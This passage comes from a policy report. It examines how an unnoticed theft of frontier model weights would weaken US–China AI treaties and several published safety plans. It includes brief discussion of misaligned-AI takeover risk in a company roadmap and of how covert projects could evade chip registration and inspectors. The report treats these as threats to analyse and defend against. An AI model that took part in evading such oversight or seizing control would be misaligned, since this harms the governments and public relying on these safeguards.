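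A theft before signing would still weaken the agreement in several ways. The draft lets countries keep running existing models, which would include a stolen one. Its articles on training, chips and research do not require a country to list the models it holds or explain how it got them. The retraining limit would not protect the model's safeguards either, since the attacks described earlier used far less computing than it allows. Anyone may keep 16 H100s unregistered, enough to hold a complete copy of the trillion-weight model in the example. Scher and colleagues consider lowering this chip limit to eight, but eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, and the same model would still fit if compressed to half a byte per weight.

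Scher and colleagues anticipate much of this problem, though for models in general. They concede that nobody can stop people from using weights that developers have already released. They also find it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. In 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They write that if a model could automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control inference, by more invasive means, and verification might become impossible. AI now does a growing part of building its successors, so their 2025 assumption about capability has weakened even without a theft. A theft makes verification harder by putting a capable model where inspectors do not know to look.

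The draft treaty's voting rules would also protect a country that had stolen a copy, because a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council. The Council at first has only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenged country has no right to refuse an inspection, although no member has yet requested one. The draft could remove the vote of whichever country is under suspicion.

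### Checking limits on research

Scher's June 2026 study covers the part of the draft that is hardest to police. It lists 28 ways to check for forbidden AI research, including informants, search warrants, sting operations, auditors inside companies and automatic review of code. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult challenge.

Stolen copies become much more dangerous once AI can do research. Until then, a secret project needs both chips and people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues put the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when someone disappears into a military institute. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and the weights of a capable model, and a thief already has the weights. Copies of a model also replace some of the people who might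 have talked to an inspector.

Monitoring inference would not fill the gap. Scher thinks it gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant chips, because inference needs so few. Scher also doubts that company security can withstand a well-resourced state, so the study does not assume that the weights are safe from theft.

Another mechanism would allow registered chips to run only approved models. This would stop a thief from running its copy at a registered site unless it could disguise the copy as an approved model. Scher notes that similar technology for preventing the copying of films and music has a poor record.

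Inspectors could also test each country's models regularly and look for improvements that its declared work does not explain. A sudden jump might come from secret research or from theft, and either would be worth investigating. But these tests would miss a stolen copy that the thief kept hidden.

Informants are probably the most useful check after a theft, because relying on them does not require knowing where the model is in advance. A hidden site of 10,000 chips needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. Informants are less likely to expose sixteen chips in a back room, which need hardly any staff. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most likely ways to find covert projects, but is uncertain how well countries could verify research limits overall.

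### Bargaining when one side overrates its position

The two sides have to reach an agreement before they can verify it, and an unnoticed theft makes reaching one harder. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points in total, the winner of a race takes them all, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. A race is then worth 85 points on average to the two sides combined.

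A leader that puts its chance of winning at 0.88, as in the earlier moratorium example, expects about 75 points from racing and will not accept a deal that gives it less. A rival that has secretly caught up through theft puts its own chance at 0.50 and will not accept less than 42.5. These minimums add up to more than 117 points, but only 100 are available, so there is no deal. If both knew about the theft, each would settle for 42.5, leaving 15 points to share.

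A leader that allows for a 30% chance of theft still demands 65 points, which leaves the rival too little. Its demand would leave the rival enough only if it put the chance of theft at about 54% or more, or if both sides put the risk of catastrophe at about 28% or more. These numbers are invented, but a leader that overrates its position can demand too much and lose an agreement that would have helped it.

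A rival with a stolen copy cannot easily correct the leader's mistaken view of its own lead. If the rival explains why it wants better terms, it admits the theft, and the leader fixes the security hole. If it doesn't explain, its demands look unreasonable, and the leader may decide that the rival is not serious and go back to racing. Negotiators should treat a rival's surprising confidence as evidence of theft, but only weak evidence, because, as Goldstein and Salib argue, China would reject permanent second place anyway.

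Chips are a safer basis for bargaining than better models, as they are for pause conditions. A negotiator who asks for favourable terms because America has far more AI compute is much less likely to be mistaken about that advantage than one who cites a better model.

Countries that disagree about a fact can also make an agreement's terms depend on that fact. For example, each side's share of some joint benefit could depend on how its best declared model does in tests that both sides observe. A rival with a stolen copy would then have to either declare the copy or accept the terms meant for a country that is behind.

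### Possible repairs

The three repairs below are this report's own suggestions, and nobody has tested them.

A treaty could require each country to list every model it holds above a certain capability, including models it did not build. An honest list would correct the leader's false belief about its lead. Even if a country left a stolen copy off its list, having the copy would be a clear violation that informants could easily report. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an engineer who knew about a stolen copy would have no obvious breach to report unless the copy was doing forbidden work. However, inspectors could never prove that a list was complete, and the leader would have to describe its own secret models, which might help a thief choose its next target.

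No country would declare a stolen model if doing so brought sanctions, so the list probably needs an amnesty. A country that declared its copies within, say, 60 days could run them at registered sites without penalty for the theft. The amnesty should cover only thefts committed before negotiations began, to avoid encouraging last-minute ones. Many people in the victim's country would resent a reward for stealing, with some justification. The declaration might also frighten the leader into racing, since in the racing models described earlier more knowledge sometimes raises the risk. A neutral body could keep the declarations confidential and use them only to set limits, but the draft by Scher and colleagues would not allow this, because its technical body passes everything it learns to both governments.

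The third possibility is to limit chips instead of models. Each country would switch off an agreed share of its AI chips while inspectors watch, and use the rest only at registered sites. This works whichever models the countries hold, and inspectors do not have to understand any code to see that a machine is off. But if research speed grows as the square root of compute, a country would have to switch off three-quarters of its chips to halve its research speed, and it would lose many useful services too. Inspectors would still need to check what the remaining chips were doing and search for hidden ones.

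The terms would also be difficult to settle. Equal ceilings would eliminate the American advantage in compute, while equal percentage cuts would preserve it, which China would probably resist. The United States could compromise by making deeper cuts in return for inspections of suspected sites in China without a Chinese veto. A planner limited to one repair should probably choose limits on chips, since the other two depend on the thief telling the truth.

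### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

At their summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they agreed to nothing that inspectors could check. Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the channel in statements, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

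On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In the same interview, he called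 American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The published accounts mention no limit on training, count of chips or inspection of data centres. Some of the terms they describe would still work if a model were stolen. Shared testing methods are just as useful to a country with a stolen model, and the promise about military decisions applies to any model, though nobody outside a command centre can see whether a person or a machine made the decision. The American bargaining position is more vulnerable to theft. If Trump and Bessent are relying on a lead in models, an unnoticed theft may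 already have erased it. A lead in chips would be more secure, and Bessent believes China's chip industry is probably many years behind.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A useful small step would be to agree on a definition of an incident that includes the loss of control over any dangerous model, however a country obtained it. A government whose stolen copy had leaked to a criminal group could then warn the other side without having to explain where the model came from.

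## Comparing published plans

Researchers and companies have gone further than the two governments and published detailed plans for developing advanced AI safely. Most of these plans give somebody time to be careful, which an unnoticed theft could take away. Five questions show how the plans differ if, as before, a rival copied the leader's best model three months ago and nobody on the leader's side knows.

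1. Does the plan's main benefit survive the theft?
2. Does any step leave the planners worse off than if they had skipped it?
3. Would the planners notice the theft?
4. What would they do on discovering it?
5. If nobody has stolen anything, what does the plan's protection against theft cost?

The list includes what each plan gives up because anyone can make a plan theft-proof by giving up everything a thief could take. The verdicts are this report's interpretation, and the planners might dispute some of them.

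### Leads that pay for safety

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and argued that democracies had to reach superintelligence well before China. He thought the most dangerous period would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research and each model quickly builds a better one. A country about two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead during the explosion, perhaps by delaying for six months to make sure its systems were safe, or by moving a large share of its compute from making AI more capable to aligning it. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only two months would leave no margin.

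In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly breaks a treaty could win outright. He therefore wanted America to offer China a deal only once it "becomes clear that the US will decisively win". China would accept safety rules and limits on spreading the technology, and America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

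Aschenbrenner knew that theft would ruin this plan. The scenario that worried him most was China stealing an AI that could do AI research just before the intelligence explosion began. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he wrote in Situational Awareness. The plan would then lose its main benefit, and two of its steps would become harmful. The first is the delay. Suppose American leaders believe they are 24 months ahead and delay for six months. A rival with a current copy, working at 53% of American speed, would be about three months ahead when the delay ended, while the Americans would think they still led by more than 20 months. The second is the offer to China, which the Americans would hold back until victory looked certain to them, even though China would know it was not.

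The people carrying out Aschenbrenner's plan would probably not notice if theft had erased their lead. Aschenbrenner describes a Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of copying the company's AI code into a notes application and exporting it as PDF files. He says the man came under suspicion only because he was careless in other ways, such as starting companies in China. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that American laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China downloaded their research every night. Andreessen gave no evidence, but if he was right, China's copy would never be more than a day old.

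After discovering the theft, Aschenbrenner wrote, "we would also have to race through the intelligence explosion," and he expected this to bring enormous risks. He meant the passage as a warning, but he offered no other response.

To prevent theft of the weights, he wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, staff with security clearances working in sealed rooms, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. Data centres used for inference would need the same protection, because they hold the weights too. A security expert told him that China would probably succeed if stealing the weights was its top priority, even if companies did everything they could, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

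If nobody has stolen anything, this security is the plan's main drawback. Some people objected that it would slow American laboratories too much, and Aschenbrenner replied that it was better to keep an advantage growing at 90% speed than to lose all of it. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would erase a 12-month lead, the security saves as much time as it loses once it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points. For a two-month lead, it would have to lower the chance by 60 points. This calculation leaves out terrorists and runaway AI, which justify good security however small the lead.

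Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026 without public proof of such a leak, though one could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is a newer argument for a large lead. It describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic wants to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by stopping chip smuggling, closing off Chinese access to foreign data centres, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and punishing distillation. It also wants to promote American AI abroad.

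Anthropic argues that the lead would help safety because, in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China have the best prospects "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

Anthropic attributes China's progress to its talent and to two workarounds, evading chip controls and distilling American models. It never mentions theft of weights, which is surprising because the company later delayed its next generation of models partly to better protect their weights.

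A theft would erase America's lead in models but not its lead in compute. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If research speed grows as the square root of compute, a Chinese project with a copy of America's latest models would work at about 30% of the American pace. Starting level, America would need about 17 months to rebuild a 12-month lead, or nearly three years to rebuild a 24-month one. The estimate extrapolates the square-root rule a long way and assumes that no second theft follows. Still, it means that chip controls would let America recover, which Aschenbrenner does not promise in his plan.

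A plan's forecast dates would do harm if people relied on them and they proved wrong. Anthropic expects that when American laboratories make a big advance in 2028, "China will not have access to similar AI capabilities until 2029 or 2030". A power company that scheduled its repairs by that forecast would finish a year or two late if China had those capabilities in 2028. American war planners made a similar mistake when they relied on 1953 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1949.

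Part of the safety benefit would last until someone discovered the theft. Companies skip tests when they think a rival is close, so American companies that did not know about the theft would go on testing. Once they found out, they would face the full pressure to skip tests all at once. Anthropic does not say what should happen then. It does want laboratories and the government to share information about distillation attacks, and they could use the same channels to warn each other of a break-in.

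Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic thinks an army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Ding's research found that earlier general-purpose technologies changed armies much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform them, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. He also rejects the choice between American leadership and authoritarian rule, since companies combine American and Chinese components. The American start-up Perplexity, for instance, lets its subscribers use a Chinese model.

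If Ding is right about slow adoption, a stolen model and a lead are both worth much less to an army or an economy. But a thief would benefit soonest by using the model in its own laboratory, where a few skilled people can quickly change how they work. Ding points out that change takes time there too. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any of the code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up after the AI. That slowed them down, but it is far from a delay of decades.

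Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and quotes a paper by Armstrong and his co-authors that models an AI race. But the sentence he quotes is about adding teams to the race, not the size of the lead. When teams in that model know each other's strength, the front-runner takes more precautions the further ahead it is, which supports Anthropic's position.

Ding's point about chip controls is stronger. Tighter controls will make China less willing to cooperate, and they may speed up its efforts to make its own chips. Cooperation matters especially if inspectors later want to use features built into chips to verify an agreement. Ding accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile. They are the part of Anthropic's plan that would still work after a theft, so if no theft has happened, the lost cooperation is the downside of that robustness.

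### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a plan that does not require a lead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state comes close to dominating the others through superintelligence, its rivals will intervene, possibly with cyberattacks or missile strikes. "[S]tates will act to disable threatening AI projects", they write in a passage quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Because every government knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying for dominance.

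*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival superpowers can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. It also recommends that states track chips and protect model weights, mainly to keep both away from terrorists and other rogue groups.

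Theft could weaken the deterrence plan even though the plan doesn't rely on anyone having a lead. A government can only threaten what it can find, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the likely targets as foreign AI data centres and the compute and energy supplies that frontier training needs. A rival with a stolen model can skip the training run that would have drawn attention to it.

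A rival with a copy that the United States doesn't know about would also reach any danger point sooner than watchers expect. Suppose the United States thinks China is six months behind, but China has a current copy and works at 53% of American speed. Without the copy, China would need about 11 months to cover those six months of American progress, so American forecasts of when China will reach a danger point are about 11 months too late. This makes the plan's main benefit much weaker, and waiting for a warning sign becomes harmful because the rival may already have passed it.

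The theft also makes deterrence unequal. In a nuclear standoff, each side expects to suffer in return if it attacks. A country that has the other side's best model in a hidden building can attack the owner's data centres and keep the model even if its own data centres are destroyed. It would fear losing most of its chips, so it is still deterred, but less than the owner thinks.

Critics have raised several of these problems without assuming a theft. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable signal for retaliation and that AI development has no equivalent. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects to "unclear and unmonitorable red lines" and doubts that sabotage could deny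 a rival progress for long. A stolen copy makes both monitoring and sabotage harder, because it removes some of the signs of progress and, if stored in several places, survives the loss of any one data centre.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They think capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent threat to their survival, so the practical task is to find measures that keep such threats stable. MIRI agrees that states will not stay passive. This is a good reply to the objection that sabotage is dangerous, because governments may resort to it whether or not a plan recommends it. However, it does not solve the problem of an unnoticed theft, because the victim would still be willing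 to strike but would not know that it had a reason to, or where to aim.

Unlike Anthropic, Hendrycks and his co-authors offer a ready response to a discovered theft, which is to disable the thief's project. It could also be the most dangerous response in any of these plans, because the victim would be striking at a nuclear power with a poor idea of where the copies are. Even if nobody has stolen anything, there is a standing risk that a false alarm will lead to an attack. The American reaction to Khrushchev's missile boasts suggests that this risk is not small. Governments could lower it by watching chips and inference sites as well as training, but they would then need much of the inspection system that an agreement would require.

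### Plans graded by political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted AI safety plans by how much political will there might be and how much lead time it would provide. Plan A needs enough will for a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the American government helps to gain time, possibly by sabotaging rivals. In Plan C, a responsible company uses its own lead to work on safety, with little government help. In Plan D, the leading company will not slow down, and a few concerned employees do what they can.

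Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project later wrote a rough roadmap for Plan C, which *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. In Plan C, the company has a lead of 1 to 12 months. It keeps developing until its AI could, with some further work, take over AI research and the safety work on its successors. The company then stops and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. It then hands the management of further development to the AI, keeping a little of the lead so that the AI does not have to rush. Greenblatt and Larsen think the most likely result of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI, because the company has so little time.

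If a rival steals the model, the pause destroys this plan's main benefit. Suppose the company believes it has a nine-month lead, pauses for six months and plans to keep three in reserve. A rival that copied the model when the pause began, and works at 53% of the company's normal speed, is about three months ahead when the AI takes over. The AI must then hurry, which the reserve was meant to prevent. The pause is also a good time to steal the model, because a copy taken in the last week is as current as one taken in the first.

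The company would probably not notice an ordinary theft, but the roadmap does include an argument for bad security, which applies when American companies can coordinate, their weights and methods leak easily, and Chinese progress comes mostly from those leaks. Greenblatt and Larsen write that "if you slow down early, this slowdown is basically free", because China slows down too. They suggest American companies might then move only as fast as China would by itself.

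Matching China's pace works best if planners set the speed by assuming that China already has the best American model. At 53% of full speed, American companies would take a little over 11 months to make six months of progress, which gives them about five extra months for safety work. If China does have a current copy, the two sides stay level. If it does not, and works at only 25% of full American speed, the American lead grows by about three months over the same period. Planners can therefore set this speed without knowing whether a theft has happened.

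The plan to match China's speed fails if American companies do not all slow down, because one that didn't would overtake the cautious ones. It also depends on knowing how many chips China has. If China pooled its laboratories' chips, the plan would not give a large safety margin, since the matching speed would be close to full speed.

The roadmap also mentions an option in which the responsible company stops improving its AI and lets others overtake it. The company would put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever leads. This plan works just as well after a theft because it doesn't depend on the company's lead, but Greenblatt and Larsen think company leaders would be very unlikely to accept it.

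Plan B has the same difficulty as MAIM if its government relies on sabotage, because the government may not know what to attack. Plan D survives better than Plan C because it assumes almost nothing. In its desperate version, the company trains ever more capable AI and "there's nothing the safety team can do about it". The team's tests and monitoring do not help very much, but they help about as much whether or not a rival has a copy.

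### An agreement that allows for cheating

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, develops Plan A into a detailed scenario. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the agreement works. The two governments control the few factories that make AI chips, trace existing chips, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. AI then advances under a limit that rises at the same rate for both countries, and people everywhere can use the results. In the mid-2030s, development stops at AI about as able as the best human experts, and that AI works on alignment for several years.

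The planners assume that each side will cheat. They expect to find 98.5% of existing chips and suppose that China secretly uses the rest to build the most dangerous AI it can. Alexander reports that they estimate this would take "somewhere north of a decade". They use that figure to decide how long the agreement can safely last.

The scenario also accounts for research methods leaking. Under *additional research for plan a*, a post from the AI Futures Project, one of the scenario's designers writes that "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The governments therefore let AI improve mainly by adding chips and hold back new methods, which a hidden project could copy. They also plan to limit the audited data centres' connections so tightly that sending out a model's weights would take decades.

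The main benefit mostly survives a theft. A thief could already use an approved model openly, so a hidden copy would give it little beyond freedom from monitoring. A copy from before the agreement is more worrying. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the agreement starts. Suppose the leading laboratory has a quarter of the world's compute. By the square-root rule, a hidden project with 1.4% would work at about 24% of the laboratory's speed, so stealing a model six months ahead of its own would save it about two years, which is a large part of a decade but less than the whole margin.

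The timing of the deal matters more. The same designer calls covert projects "much more worrying" if the agreement starts after AI has begun to automate its own development. A model stolen before signing would then be able to do AI research for the hidden project. The AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and is still quite uncertain.

The planners would not notice the theft itself, but auditors might notice the hidden chips. A reader on the AI Futures Project site quotes the planners as putting the chance that a covert project stays hidden and moves fast enough to win at "less than 10% in this particular scenario". The reader replies that China might join and cheat just to slow America down, whether or not its own project succeeds. This objection is fair, because a low chance of winning deters cheating only if the cheater has something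 to lose. A country caught by inspectors would lose the agreement, but it may value a few years of American delay more.

Signing is the step that could do harm. Another critic, Tom Davidson, worries about "dry tinder", his term for the large stock of chips that builds up while the agreement holds research back. If the agreement collapsed, both governments could quickly use those chips for an intelligence explosion, and a government with a secret model and secret research would start with an advantage. Alexander explains how each side would learn of cheating, but not what the victim should do next. Cheating would probably end the agreement and restart the race with more chips on both sides.

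If nobody has stolen anything, the plan means a decade of delay and the loss of most of the American lead. Alexander answers that the economy would still grow extremely fast during the delay, because the approved AI would already be as capable as the best people. The lead is harder to give up. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that China would like the deal because it gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would reject it for the same reason. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment".

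### The answers side by side

Of the plans covered in earlier sections, Amodei's pacing proposals survive in part. Outside evaluation and chip controls still work after a theft, but a slowdown planned to last as long as the lead does not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement mostly survives because it gives up the American lead in advance, though inspectors could miss a stolen model on hidden chips. Defensive acceleration survives badly where defenders rely on a head start from early access to a model, but well elsewhere.

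The table gives the answers for the plans with a full account here. "Not covered" means that the planners give no answer.

| Plan | Main benefit after a theft | Step that turns harmful | Would the planners notice? | Response on discovery | Cost if there was no theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Lost | A six-month delay; a late offer to China | Probably not | Race | About 10% of research speed, for security |
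| Anthropic's *2028* | Lead in models lost, lead in compute kept | Timing defences for 2029 or 2030 | Not covered | Not covered | Chip controls that make cooperation harder |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Much weaker | Waiting for a warning sign | Only if the thief's project is visible | Sabotage | Risk of an attack on a false alarm |
| Plan C, usual version | Lost | The pause | Probably not | Not covered | Nothing extra, as it has no protection |
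| Plan C, matching China's pace | Kept | None, if American companies coordinate | No need to | Keep the same speed | About five months of delay in the example |
| *AI 2040* (Plan A) | Mostly kept | Signing, if the agreement then collapses | Perhaps, through hidden chips | Not covered in Alexander's account | Ten years of delay and most of the American lead |

The entries in the first column depend mostly on what each plan's advantage consists of. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead is in models and methods, which a thief can copy. Anthropic's lead also rests on chips, so part of it would survive a theft. The agreement in *AI 2040* depends on finding chips, and stealing a file doesn't make chips easier to hide, although it lets the thief do more with the few it hides.

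*Superintelligence Strategy* does not fit this explanation. It depends on neither better models nor more chips, but a theft weakens it badly because the plan requires knowing how far the rival has got. A plan that does not rely on a lead can therefore still be vulnerable to an unnoticed theft. In the plan to match China's pace, by contrast, the planners do not try to find out what China has. They choose a speed that would be acceptable if China had the best American model.

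The column on discovery is the emptiest, and its two active responses, racing and sabotage, both make a disaster more likely. Planners who worried about theft mostly thought about preventing it. Aschenbrenner wrote an essay on how to protect weights but only a few sentences on what would happen after a theft. A government with no written response when it discovers a theft will have to decide in a hurry, under pressure from people who want to drop every precaution.

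The plans also differ in how many parties must agree. A single company can carry out the usual version of Plan C, though that version loses its main benefit after a theft. Matching China's pace requires the agreement of all the leading American companies and probably their government. *AI 2040* also requires Beijing's. Including more parties leaves fewer competitors who could take advantage of the pause, but it also means more of them can refuse. Chip controls are a partial exception, because America and its allies can tighten them without Chinese consent, and they keep working even if a theft goes unnoticed.
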